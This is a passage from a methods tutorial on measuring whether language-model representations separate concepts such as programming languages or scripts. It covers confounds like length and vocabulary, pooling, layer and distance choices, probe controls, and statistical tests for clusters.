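The earlier boundary claim covered only functions that solve the same tasks, because programs on different subjects may separate by subject. Programs can also differ in length, format and vocabulary.

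The length of the examples alone can have a large effect on measured similarity. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, used solutions to programming-contest problems in 11 languages. The average solution had 279 characters in Python, 364 in C++ and 1,705 in Rust. Across the layers of three code models, the more two languages differed in solution length, the less similar their average representations tended to be (absolute correlations of 0.24 to 0.49). In one model, the languages' similarity to English correlated with code length at up to 0.96, so ranking them by that similarity would give nearly the same order as ranking them by length.

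The researchers then kept only solutions of 200 to 800 characters, which brought the average lengths to 371 for C++ and 384 for Python. But only 38% of the Python solutions were in that range, and they were longer than typical Python solutions. Matching for length therefore narrows the kind of text a boundary claim covers.

The format of the examples can also affect the distance between their representations. Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied function vectors, which represent a task that a model has picked up from examples in its prompt. Vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. If the C++ programs came from forum answers and the Python programs from plain files, the difference in format alone could produce a gap.

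Shared variable names and comments can also make the languages look more alike than they are. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) used 581 code snippets, each in seven languages, from a tutorial site where solutions to the same problem share variable names and usually comments. A C++ snippet and a Python snippet might then be close because both contain the name `arr` and the same English comment. Removing the comments and renaming the variables would reduce this effect.

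Keywords are harder to deal with, because a Python function without `def` is no longer Python. Whether they are a problem depends on the purpose. `def` and `#include` are good evidence for picking a compiler, but a gap that comes from keywords and semicolons would mislead someone deciding whether to run a memory-leak checker.

A researcher can find out how much of the distance between two concepts comes from the tokens alone by also measuring it at layer 0. At that layer, before the model has done any processing, each token has the same vector in every context. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) used the average of these vectors as a baseline for predicting brain activity. If C++ and Python are as far apart at layer 0 as at layer 15, relative to the spread within each language, differences in vocabulary may account for the whole gap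 at layer 15.

### A crossed design with 100 problems

In a *crossed design*, every problem appears in every language. For example, 100 problems might each be solved once in C++ and once in Python. Both languages then cover the same topics, so differences in topic can't separate the languages.

We can then find each program's *nearest neighbour*, the program whose representation is closest to its own. A Python solution to problem 12 has 199 possible neighbours:

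- 99 Python solutions to other problems
- 1 C++ solution to problem 12
- 99 C++ solutions to other problems

If the neighbour were random, it would be in the same language 99/199 of the time, or about 50%. It would solve the same problem 1/199 of the time, or about 0.5%. These chance rates help us interpret the results:

| Neighbour in the same language | Neighbour solves the same problem | What the pattern suggests |
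|---|---|---|
| about 50% | about 0.5% | Neither language nor problem has much effect on which programs are closest. |
| about 75% | about 0.5% | Language has some effect, and problem has little. |
| nearly 100% | nearly 0% | Language has a strong effect and outweighs any effect of the problem. |
| nearly 0% | nearly 100% | Problem outweighs language. |
| about 60% | about 40% | Both have an effect, and which is stronger varies between programs. |

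No neighbour can share both the language and the problem, so a high value for one percentage limits how high the other can be. Suppose a program's point is 5 away from the solution to the same problem in another language, and 4 away from the closest solution to a different problem in the same language. Its nearest neighbour is then in the same language, even if the model represents the problem very clearly. If the first distance were 3, the nearest neighbour would be the solution to the same problem.

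So the model may still represent the problem even when the result for language is nearly 100%. To check, we can look for the Python program's nearest neighbour among the C++ programs only, where a program picked at random has a 1 in 100 chance of solving the same problem. If the nearest neighbour solves the same problem 80% of the time, the layer represents both the language and the problem, but the language has a larger effect on the distances.

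The result also depends on the choice of problems. If 20 of them are slight variations on sorting a list, some Python solutions will be very close to each other, and more of the neighbours will be in the same language. The result can therefore change even when the model and the two languages stay the same, so the researcher should describe how varied the problems are.

### The same sentence in two scripts

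A C++ program and a Python program that solve the same problem rarely do exactly the same thing. For example, large whole numbers can overflow in C++ but not in Python. Serbian offers a cleaner comparison because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. "Good day" is "Dobar dan" or "Добар дан", and a fixed rule converts one into the other without changing the words.

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, varied the surface form of a sentence while keeping its meaning fixed. The study used 30 sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Each sentence was written in English, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic, for a total of 270. Karne ran them through five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token in three or four layers of each model.

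The measure of similarity was the number of features active on both sentences divided by the number active on either (the *Jaccard similarity*). These are the averages over all the models and layers:

| Pair of sentences | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Same original, different scripts | 0.58 |
| Same paraphrase, different scripts | 0.59 |
| Original and paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Original and paraphrase, different scripts | 0.47 |
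| Unrelated Serbian sentences, different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, one Serbian and one English | 0.19 |

If two sentences activate the same number of features, a similarity of 0.58 means they share about 73% of them. Unrelated sentences in different scripts share about 44%, so most of the overlap between scripts is not specific to the sentence's meaning.

Karne concluded that changing the script alters the features less than rewording the sentence does. This is true on average, but not for every model. In the smallest model, the similarity was 0.50 across scripts and about 0.61 between paraphrases, so changing the script altered the features more. The two similarities were nearly equal in the model with 1 billion parameters. The conclusion held for the three larger models, and in the largest, the similarity was 0.65 across scripts and about 0.50 between paraphrases.

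Thirty sets is a small sample, but the result held in a larger follow-up. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), Karne used 300 professionally translated sentences, had native speakers check the paraphrases, and matched the length of each unrelated sentence to within three words. In the largest Gemma model, the average similarity was 0.73 across scripts, 0.66 between English paraphrases, and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian versions in the same alphabet.

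Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, seem to contradict this. When they converted Hindi and other languages to the Latin alphabet, the overlap between the converted and original text was typically below 0.3. But they compared only neurons and features selective for particular languages, while Karne compared all active features. They also used different languages and models. A researcher who compared C++ and Python using only language-selective features would probably find little overlap too, even if the programs shared many other features.

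Karne's design suggests adding a second Python solution for each problem to the test on code. This would show whether translating a program into C++ moves its representation further than rewriting it in Python. If it doesn't, the distance between a C++ program and its Python counterpart is weak evidence for two concepts.

### Turning a program into one point

A program has many tokens, each with its own representation. One option is to compare a single token that occurs in both languages, such as `return`. This tests whether the surrounding language changes how the model represents that token, but it doesn't test how the model represents the whole program.

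Researchers usually represent a whole program by the last token's representation or by the average over all tokens (*mean pooling*). In models such as Llama, each token's representation depends only on the text up to that point, so the last token's is the only one that can reflect the whole program. But a C++ program usually ends in `}`, and a Python program often ends in `)`. The last token's representation could separate the languages almost perfectly just because these brackets differ. Adding the same closing line to every program avoids this, though that line becomes part of the context.

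The average depends less on how a program ends, but it gives a lot of weight to common tokens such as braces and semicolons. It can also depend on the program's length. Some models have *massive activations*, which *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes as extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in one Qwen model. One such value adds 80 to the average of a 100-token program but only 20 to the average of a 400-token program. Leaving out tokens with extreme values should prevent this.

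No method has worked consistently better in experiments. In the follow-up on Serbian, mean pooling made different kinds of pairs look more alike, and taking the maximum over all tokens gave similarities above 0.94 for every kind of pair. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that the mean and the maximum behaved similarly, while the last token could be unstable. It compared the models' representations directly rather than sets of SAE features, which may explain the disagreement. A reasonable approach is to choose one method in advance and report the other as a check.

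### Choosing the layer

The last layer is a poor default because the model uses it to predict the next token. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. An intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task, by between 2% and 16% on average, and the best layer was often around the middle.

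Diera and colleagues also used the middle layer, after two checks. They trained probes to predict what kind of problem a program solved, and in two of the three models the probes did best about 50% to 60% of the way through the model. They also looked for layers where solutions to the same problem in different languages were much more alike than solutions to different problems. Probes for the programming language didn't help them choose a layer, because they were almost perfectly accurate at nearly every one.

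These checks suit a study of what programs in different languages have in common, but they could bias the answer to our question because they favour layers where the problem matters and the language may matter less. Choosing the layer with the most accurate language probe would create the opposite bias. It is safer to choose the layer for a reason that doesn't depend on the answer, or to choose it using one set of problems and test on another. Layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, from the earlier boundary claim, is close to the middle of the model's 32 layers.

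### Choosing the distance measure

*Euclidean distance* is the straight-line distance between two vectors, so it depends on both their direction and their length. K-means uses this distance. Cosine similarity ignores length, which suits models such as Llama because they rescale each representation to a standard size before a layer uses it.

Cosine similarity has a serious weakness, which Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, explain by writing it as a sum with one term per dimension:

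cosine(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + u₃v₃ + …) / (length of u × length of v)

If one dimension is much larger than the rest, its term can account for nearly the whole sum. The invented vectors for C++, (3, 2, 0), and Python, (3, 0, 2), show the effect. Let a recipe be (−3, 0, 0), and add a fourth dimension that equals 50 for every text:

| | C++ and Python | C++ and recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine without the large dimension | 0.69 | −0.83 |
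| Cosine with the large dimension | 0.998 | 0.992 |

The recipe now looks almost as similar to C++ as Python does, although the new dimension says nothing about the differences between the texts.

In real models, a single dimension can dominate cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in two layers of XLNet, an older model, one dimension out of 768 contributed over 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. When they removed one dimension from a late layer of BERT, the new similarities explained only 5% of the variation in the old ones. These dominant dimensions did not have a similarly large influence on the models' predictions.

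This affects some newer models more than others. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, computed a vector for negation in each of four languages by subtracting the representations of positive sentences from those of negative ones. The average cosine between the four vectors was 0.960 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.658 in Llama 3.1 8B. With one large dimension set to zero in each model, the averages were 0.643 and 0.657, so that dimension accounted for Gemma's higher average. Removing it from Gemma's vectors hardly changed how well they added or removed negation in translations.

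Subtracting the average representation (*centring*) removes a large value that is the same for every text. This makes a big difference for code. Diera and colleagues found that random pairs of programs had an average cosine of 0.74 to 0.98, depending on the model and layer, so a raw cosine of 0.9 between C++ and Python would be very weak evidence that the model represents them similarly. If a dimension with large values also varies a lot between texts, it can dominate both cosine and Euclidean distance even after centring. The researcher can then *standardize* each dimension by also dividing it by its standard deviation.

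*Mahalanobis distance* also allows for correlations between dimensions. It is the Euclidean distance after whitening, the rescaling that Park and colleagues applied to unembedding vectors:

distance² = (x − y)ᵀ Cov⁻¹ (x − y)

Suppose the C++ and Python averages differ by 6 in one direction and by 2 in another, uncorrelated direction. Programs in the same language have a standard deviation of 12 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second. The first difference contributes more to the squared Euclidean distance (6² = 36 against 2² = 4), but the second contributes more to the squared Mahalanobis distance ((2/0.5)² = 16 against (6/12)² = 0.25), which divides each difference by the standard deviation before squaring it.

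Mahalanobis distance is therefore good at finding small but consistent differences. This is useful for measuring separability, but it can also magnify a direction that has little effect on the model. To measure separability, we should compute the covariance within each language. If the covariance includes the difference between the languages, whitening shrinks the gap we want to measure.

Estimating the covariance also takes a lot of data, and the 200 programs in the crossed design are too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions. Whitening them within the dimensions they span generally puts all the programs at exactly the same distance from each other, which was also the problem in the six-token example of bleggs and rubes. The researcher could estimate the covariance from tens of thousands of other programs, reduce the number of dimensions first, or standardize each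 dimension separately. With only a few hundred programs, cosine or Euclidean distance after standardizing is a sensible main measure.

### A third set for comparison

Suppose the average representations of C++ and Python are 8 apart. That distance means little without other texts for comparison.

English descriptions of the same 100 problems make a good comparison because they keep the topic fixed. If the descriptions are 40 away from both C++ and Python, the two languages are close together by comparison. A third programming language gives a finer comparison. If Java is 9 from Python and 3 from C++, the gap between C++ and Python is typical of a large difference between programming languages. The comparison texts also need similar lengths, because length strongly affected the similarity between code and English.

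It also helps to know how far apart two samples of the same concept would be. If we split the Python programs into two random halves, their averages will differ by chance:

expected distance² = 2 × variance / programs in each half

Here the variance is the average squared distance of a program from the Python average. If the variance is 100 and each half of the Python programs has 50, the expected squared distance between the averages of the two halves is 4, so those averages will be about 2 apart. A distance of 2 between the average of 50 C++ programs and the average of 50 Python programs would then be no evidence of a difference.

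The comparison set can also change the measurement. If we centre equal numbers of C++ and Python programs on their joint average, the two language averages lie on opposite sides of it, so their cosine is −1 however similar the languages are. With the invented vectors, adding an equal number of recipes before centring changes the cosine from −1 to 0.36. Adding C or Java instead would give another value. A cosine between centred averages therefore means little unless the researcher reports which texts were used for centring.

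### What to write down before looking at the data

Two ways of pooling, 32 layers, raw or whitened vectors, and Euclidean or cosine distance give 2 × 32 × 2 × 2 = 256 ways to analyse the same programs. The researcher should therefore commit to these choices in writing, along with the purpose.

The choice of concepts can also decide the result. In *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) selected concepts whose keywords already formed clusters, such as months and weekdays. This was reasonable for studying how SAEs change existing structure, but a test of whether a concept forms a cluster would be circular if its examples were chosen this way.

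Even small decisions can follow a rule fixed in advance. In the follow-up on Serbian, two native speakers sometimes corrected the same paraphrase differently. Karne used one speaker's correction when the sentence's number in the original dataset was even and the other's when it was odd, so the choice could not depend on the results.

For the claim about memory-leak checkers, the written plan might look like this:

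| Choice | Decision |
|---|---|
| Programs | 100 problems, each with one C++ function and two Python functions, all passing the same tests |
| Controls | 200 to 800 characters per function, no comments, neutral variable names |
| Comparison sets | C and Rust functions for the same problems, and English descriptions of similar length |
| Model and layer | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15, with the other layers reported as a check |
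| Point for each program | last token of a closing line that is the same for every program |
| Preparation | each dimension standardized using a separate sample of 20,000 programs and prose texts |
| Distance | Euclidean, with cosine reported as a check |
| Evidence against the claim | C++ and Python are no further apart than two random halves of the Python set, or Rust is closer to C++ than to Python |
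| Exclusions | drop the whole problem if any of its functions fails a test or is outside the length range |

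## Testing whether there is one cluster or two

Separability and clustering need separate tests. A classifier can tell a model's representations of C++ programs from those of Python programs with high accuracy even when there is no gap between the two groups.

### Readable labels without a gap

Suppose each program has a position along some direction. The C++ positions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1, and the Python positions follow the same curve with an average of 2. The best threshold for telling them apart is halfway, at 1. This is one SD from each average, so 84% of the programs in each language fall on the correct side.

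Yet a plot of all the programs together has a single peak. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002) give a short proof of when this happens in *Is Human Height Bimodal?* A bell curve bends downwards within one SD of its average and upwards further out. If the averages are less than two SDs apart, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint, so their sum peaks there. There is still one peak at exactly two SDs. If the averages are further apart, both curves bend upwards at the midpoint, so their sum dips there between two peaks.

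| Distance between the averages | Accuracy of the best classifier | Peaks | Depth of the dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 69% | one | none |
| 2 SD | 84% | one | none |
| 2.5 SD | 89% | two | 13% |
| 3 SD | 93% | two | 36% |
| 4 SD | 98% | two | 73% |

Schilling and his co-authors found that the distribution of human height has only one peak, although textbooks often use it as an example of a distribution with two. In a US survey, young men averaged 69.3 inches and young women 64.1. That 5.2-inch difference is enough to guess a person's sex correctly from height alone about 82% of the time, but two peaks would need a difference of about 6.1 inches. A small sample can also seem to have two peaks when it comes from only one group, as in a 1914 photograph of 175 students, all men, lined up by height.

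A classifier can be perfectly accurate even if there is no gap between the two classes. Suppose program lengths vary smoothly from 200 to 800 characters, and someone labels every program over 500 characters "long". If one direction in the representations tracks length exactly, a threshold along that direction separates long programs from short ones without error.

A gap can also be invisible in every individual dimension. If C++ and Python differ by 0.2 SD in each of 400 independent dimensions, any one dimension distinguishes them with only 54% accuracy. Along the direction that combines all 400, they differ by 0.2 × √400 = 4 SD, which produces two clear peaks. The researcher therefore has to find the right direction before looking for a gap.

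### Why a perfect probe can mean nothing

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared sets of texts in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that computes 2,880 numbers per token. Each comparison used 200 texts. As with the four languages earlier, a linear probe could fit any labelling of these points perfectly. It needs a weight vector w and a constant b that satisfy one equation per text:

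w · x + b = +1 for one label, and −1 for the other

That makes 200 equations in 2,881 unknowns. If the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignments, the equations have a solution for every one of the 2²⁰⁰ (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) possible labellings, including random ones. With 5,762 points, a flat boundary could still fit half of all labellings.

The first remedy is to test the probe on programs outside its training data, where a probe trained on coin-flip labels should be about 50% accurate. All the solutions to one problem should be in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the probe might correctly classify a Python solution in the test data because it resembles a Python solution to the same problem in the training data.

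Researchers also retrain the probe on shuffled labels. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for 13 models on a three-class task. For gpt-oss-20b, accuracy was 82% with the real labels and 33.8% with shuffled ones, close to the one third that guessing would give.

The shuffled labels should go through every step of the analysis, including the choice of layer, because reporting only the best layer can make noise look like a weak result. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's medical answers were correct. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Shuffling the labels reduced the score from 0.71–0.77 to an average of 0.488 over all layers. But at the best layer for each model and style of text, the score with shuffled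 labels reached as high as 0.622.

Shuffling the labels cannot establish the paper's conclusion that its probes detect correctness rather than some spurious pattern. If the C++ programs are longer than the Python ones, a probe can succeed by detecting length. Shuffling also breaks the connection between the labels and length, so that probe's accuracy would still drop to chance.

### Control labels

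Held-out accuracy can mislead when the same items appear in both the training and test data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe could learn that "dog" is usually a noun and label it correctly in new sentences without using any grammatical information in the representation.

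To measure this, they gave each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on these *control labels* only by memorising words. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
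| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy on the real labels, but the large network could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising. Measuring selectivity also reversed the ranking of two ELMo layers. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

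Researchers now adapt control labels to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would, when transplanted, help it solve a task. States from earlier positions in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well by reading position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC, so they read more than position. For code, a researcher could shuffle the language labels among programs of similar length. The margin over that control would show how much the probe reads beyond length.

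Control labels are also an imperfect test, because a probe's high score on them may come partly from the representations. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on control labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it looked like the least selective of the probes, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that representations contain nothing about random labels. Each word keeps the same random label, so a representation that identifies the word makes the label easier to learn.

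*Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) gives an example of probes reading labels from activations that formed no visible clusters. In a plot of activations from its harder dataset, which had many text genres, the genres were almost indistinguishable. The best probe still reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed items and false alarms) of 0.71, and probes beat the control task. The plot could have hidden gaps because it compressed many dimensions into a few.

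### Measures and tests that use the labels

The *separability ratio* compares distances between the two sets with distances inside them:

ratio = average distance between texts in different sets / average distance between texts in the same set

A ratio of 1 means no separation. The researcher should leave out each text's distance from itself, which is zero. With 100 texts per set, including those zeros gives a ratio of about 1.01 even when the sets don't differ.

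The ratio is a poor guide to both accuracy and gaps. For the two bell curves whose averages are 2 SD apart on a line, it is 1.86, although there is only one peak. Now suppose the averages are 10 SD apart in one dimension, and the texts vary with an SD of 1 in that dimension and in 2,879 others. The two sets are completely separate, but

ratio ≈ √(1 + 10² / (2 × 2,880)) ≈ 1.009

The other 2,879 dimensions add so much to every distance that the gap hardly matters. The ratio therefore measures how much the label contributes to distance compared with everything else that varies.

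The *silhouette* makes a similar comparison for each point:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

Here a is the point's average distance to the other points in its cluster, and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. A point with a = 4 and b = 5 scores 0.2. An average score above 0.5 usually counts as reasonable clustering, but in the example with 2,880 dimensions the average would be about 0.009.

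A *permutation test* checks whether a difference between labelled sets is larger than chance would produce. Suppose three C++ programs have positions 5, 6 and 7 along a direction chosen in advance, and three Python programs have positions 1, 2 and 3, so the averages differ by 4. There are 20 ways to label three of the six programs "C++", and only the actual labelling puts the C++ average at least 4 above the Python average. The *p-value*, the share of labellings that give a difference at least as large as the observed one, is therefore 1/20 = 0.05.

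With more programs there are too many labellings to list, so the researcher samples some at random:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that match or beat the observed difference) / (1 + number of shuffles)

In the crossed design, labels should be shuffled only among solutions to the same problem, because those solutions are not independent.

A small p-value is not evidence of two clusters, or even of a large difference. With 1,000 programs per language, a difference of 0.2 SD would usually give p < 0.001, even though the best classifier would be right only 54% of the time.

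### Tests that look for a gap

Three common tests use only the positions of the points. Two of them rely on W, the sum of squared distances from each point to the centre of its cluster. Splitting one cluster into two always reduces W, so the reduction is evidence for two clusters only if it is larger than it would be without real clusters.

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed the *gap statistic* for this. The researcher generates reference data with no clusters, usually by spreading points evenly over the range of the real data. They then cluster both sets into k groups and compute

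Gap(k) = average of log W for the reference data − log W for the real data

The estimated number of clusters is the smallest k for which Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k + 1) − s, where s allows for random variation in the reference data. This estimate can be one, whereas the silhouette requires at least two clusters.

*SigClust* uses a bell curve as its reference instead. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013) describe the steps in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*. The researcher splits the data in two with k-means and divides W after the split by W before it to get the *cluster index*. The researcher then estimates how much the data vary in each direction, simulates many datasets from a single multidimensional bell curve with the same variation, and computes the cluster index for each in the same way. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose index is at least as low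 as the real one.

The choice of reference can change the answer. These are the cluster indexes for large samples on a line:

| Data | W after the split, as a share of W before |
|---|---|
| Even spread (reference for the gap statistic) | 25% |
| One bell curve (reference for SigClust) | 36% |
| Two bell curves, 2 SD apart | 32% |
| Two bell curves, 4 SD apart | 19% |

When the two groups are 4 SD apart, both tests find more than one cluster. At 2 SD, splitting the data in two leaves 32% of the variance within the clusters. The gap statistic finds one cluster, because splitting evenly spread data would leave less. With enough data, SigClust rejects a single cluster, because splitting a single Gaussian would leave 36%. Each answer is correct under that test's definition of a cluster.

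Neither test is reliable in every high-dimensional space. The gap statistic can keep rising as an algorithm adds small artificial clusters, and *Semiparametric Elliptical Mixture Clustering for High-Dimensional Data* (2026) found the rule with s more stable than picking the largest gap. SigClust can reject the hypothesis of one cluster just because the group is not bell-shaped. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) proposes using any single-peaked shape as the reference instead. SigClust's original version also gave many false positives when the data varied far more in one direction than in the rest, and Huang and colleagues reduced these with better estimates. Single dimensions dominate some language models' representations, so standardising first is sensible here too.

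The *dip test* looks for a second peak directly. Let F(x) be the share of points at or below x. Then

dip = the smallest possible value, over all single-peaked distributions G, of the largest difference |F(x) − G(x)|

The dip measures how far the data are from the nearest single-peaked distribution. It is close to zero for a large sample with one peak and reaches 0.25 when half the points have one value and half have another.

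The dip test needs one number per text. *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014) tests each dimension separately and divides the significance threshold by the number of points times the number of dimensions. With 200 programs and 4,096 dimensions, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.00000006. The test would also miss a gap that is spread over many dimensions and small in each one.

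*An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) applies the dip test to the distances between all pairs of points, since two clusters should produce many short distances and many long ones. But in the example with 2,880 dimensions, distances within a set average 75.9 and distances between sets average 76.5, with an SD of about 1. The two groups of distances therefore form a single peak, even though the sets are 10 SD apart.

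*Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) provides a better method for labelled programs, which chooses a direction using half the data and runs the dip test on the other half. For C++ and Python, the researcher can subtract one language's average from the other's on 50 of the 100 problems, then measure how far the programs for the other 50 problems lie along that direction. Those programs played no part in choosing the direction, so it cannot have been fitted to a chance gap among them.

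This method can miss small gaps, because 50 programs per language give only a rough estimate of the direction. In 2,880 equally variable dimensions, a true gap of 10 SD shrinks to about 7 SD along the estimated direction, which still gives two peaks, but a gap of 3 SD shrinks to 0.8 SD, which is too small to give two peaks. The result also depends on which problems fall in each half, so repeating the split many times is better. *Rank-transformed subsampling* gives a valid way to combine the results.

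### Testing clusters found in the same data

Tests on labelled programs assume that the labels were not derived from the representations. The labels "C++" and "Python" meet this assumption, but labels based on a boundary between the model's own clusters do not.

Suppose 100 points come from a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. K-means with K set to 2 cuts them near the middle, into halves that average about −0.8 and +0.8. An ordinary test finds that these averages differ by about 13 standard errors. A permutation test gives the smallest p-value it can, because shuffling the labels typically produces differences of only about 0.2. Both tests reject chance even though the data contain only one group, because they assume that the labels are unrelated to the points' positions, and k-means used those positions to assign the labels.

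*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) demonstrated the problem with 2,000 simulated datasets that contained no clusters, and showed that splitting the sample does not solve it. The researcher can find the clusters in one half, but then has to assign the points in the other half to those clusters, normally by position. In the example, points below zero go to one cluster and points above zero go to the other, so the averages in the new half are again about 1.6 apart. Splitting works for the dip test because the researcher doesn't sort the new points into groups before testing them.

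Their correction compares the observed distance only with distances that would have led the algorithm to the same clusters:

p = probability of a distance at least as large as the observed one, given that the algorithm finds these clusters

To calculate it, they slide the two clusters together and apart along the line between their centres and keep everything else fixed. In one of their examples, the centres were 4 apart, and the algorithm still found the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more.

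The condition can change the result substantially, as an invented example shows. Two clusters have two points each, in two dimensions, and each point varies with an SD of 1 in each dimension. If the centres are 3 apart, the uncorrected p-value is 0.011. Suppose the algorithm would have found these clusters only at distances of 2.8 or more, which have a probability of 0.020 if there is really only one cluster. The corrected p-value is then 0.011/0.020, or about 0.56, so a distance of 3 is unremarkable.

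The correction assumes that the data are normally distributed with a known variance, which may not be true of representations. Overestimating the variance keeps the test valid in large samples but makes real differences harder to detect. Gao and colleagues worked out the calculation for agglomerative clustering, and *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends it to k-means.

Their test also checks only whether the averages differ, so a low p-value does not show a gap between the groups. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) includes a test for multiple peaks, which can distinguish separate groups from a continuum. Researchers can also avoid the problem by turning the cluster into a rule about the text, such as "declares the type of every variable". They can then label new programs by that rule without looking at the programs' representations, and the ordinary tests apply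 again.

### Three pairs of text sets in two models

Ponde and colleagues looked for conceptual separation in three pairs of text sets, each pair harder for people to tell apart than the one before. They compared computer science with Shakespeare, information security with the theory of computation, and hateful tweets with other tweets about the 2020 US election. Each set had 100 sentences. For each sentence, they averaged the last layer's representations in gpt-oss-20b and in BERT-large (1,024 dimensions).

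They measured the separability ratio with cosine distance. They also compared how each set spreads around its average, since two sets can have the same average but different shapes. For this they reduced the representations to 50 dimensions, computed each set's covariance matrix Σ, and calculated

F = size of (Σ₁ − Σ₂) / average size of Σ₁ and Σ₂

where the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. F is 0 for sets with identical spreads. For two matrices of equal size, it reaches its maximum of 1.41 when the sets vary in entirely different directions. The p-values come from 1,000 shuffles of the labels.

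| Pair | Model | Cosine ratio | F | p-value for F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | gpt-oss-20b | 1.406 | 1.238 | < 0.001 |
| | BERT-large | 1.487 | 1.267 | < 0.001 |
| Information security and theory of computation | gpt-oss-20b | 1.358 | 1.268 | < 0.001 |
| | BERT-large | 1.505 | 1.195 | < 0.001 |
| Hateful and other tweets | gpt-oss-20b | 1.012 | 0.416 | 0.025 |
| | BERT-large | 1.012 | 0.492 | 0.130 |

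Ponde and colleagues conclude that the two academic pairs are well separated, that the more closely related pair lies closer together, and that hateful tweets are not separated from other tweets. The evidence for the first conclusion is good. A cosine ratio of 1.4 implies a gap of more than 2 standard deviations if the texts vary about equally in more than five dimensions, and plots of the three directions with the most variation also showed separate groups.

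The evidence that the related pair lies closer together is much weaker, because only two of the four comparisons go in the expected direction. In BERT, contrary to the prediction, the cosine ratio was higher for the related pair, information security and the theory of computation, than for computer science and Shakespeare. In gpt-oss-20b, the cosine ratio was lower for the related pair, as predicted, but F was higher.

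The sentences also make the academic subjects easy to recognise. One reads "Information security ensures confidentiality, integrity, and availability of data", and another begins "Theory of Computation studies". A model could separate the two sets by their names and technical terms alone. Removing the names and measuring the ratio at layer 0 would show how much of the separation comes from vocabulary.

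The tweets lacked this advantage because both sets came from the same platform, period and political event. Ponde and colleagues chose them this way to exclude differences in style and topic, but this makes the result harder to compare with those for the academic pairs. The drop from 1.4 to 1.01 could reflect the ambiguity of hate speech, or just the closer matching of the tweets. Testing two sets of election tweets with an uncontroversial difference, such as support for Trump or for Biden, would help separate these explanations.

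A ratio of 1.012 is also compatible with very different representations. If the tweets vary equally in all 2,880 dimensions, it corresponds to a gap of about 8 SD, and a probe could read the label almost perfectly. If they vary equally in only 50, the gap is about 1 SD. Neither figure is an estimate, because real representations vary unequally across dimensions, but the difference shows that we can't tell from the ratio whether the label is readable. Including each text's distance from itself would produce a ratio of 1.01, which is close to 1.012, so it matters whether the calculation included those distances. Ponde and colleagues did not report a probe for hate speech, and they note that a lack of separation does not make classification impossible.

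The covariance tests add little for the tweets. The p-value of 0.025 for gpt-oss-20b is one of six in the table, and it isn't significant under a standard correction for six tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0083. A covariance matrix for 50 dimensions has 1,275 separate entries, which is a lot to estimate from 100 sentences. The study covers only the last layer, and earlier layers often represent a text's content better.

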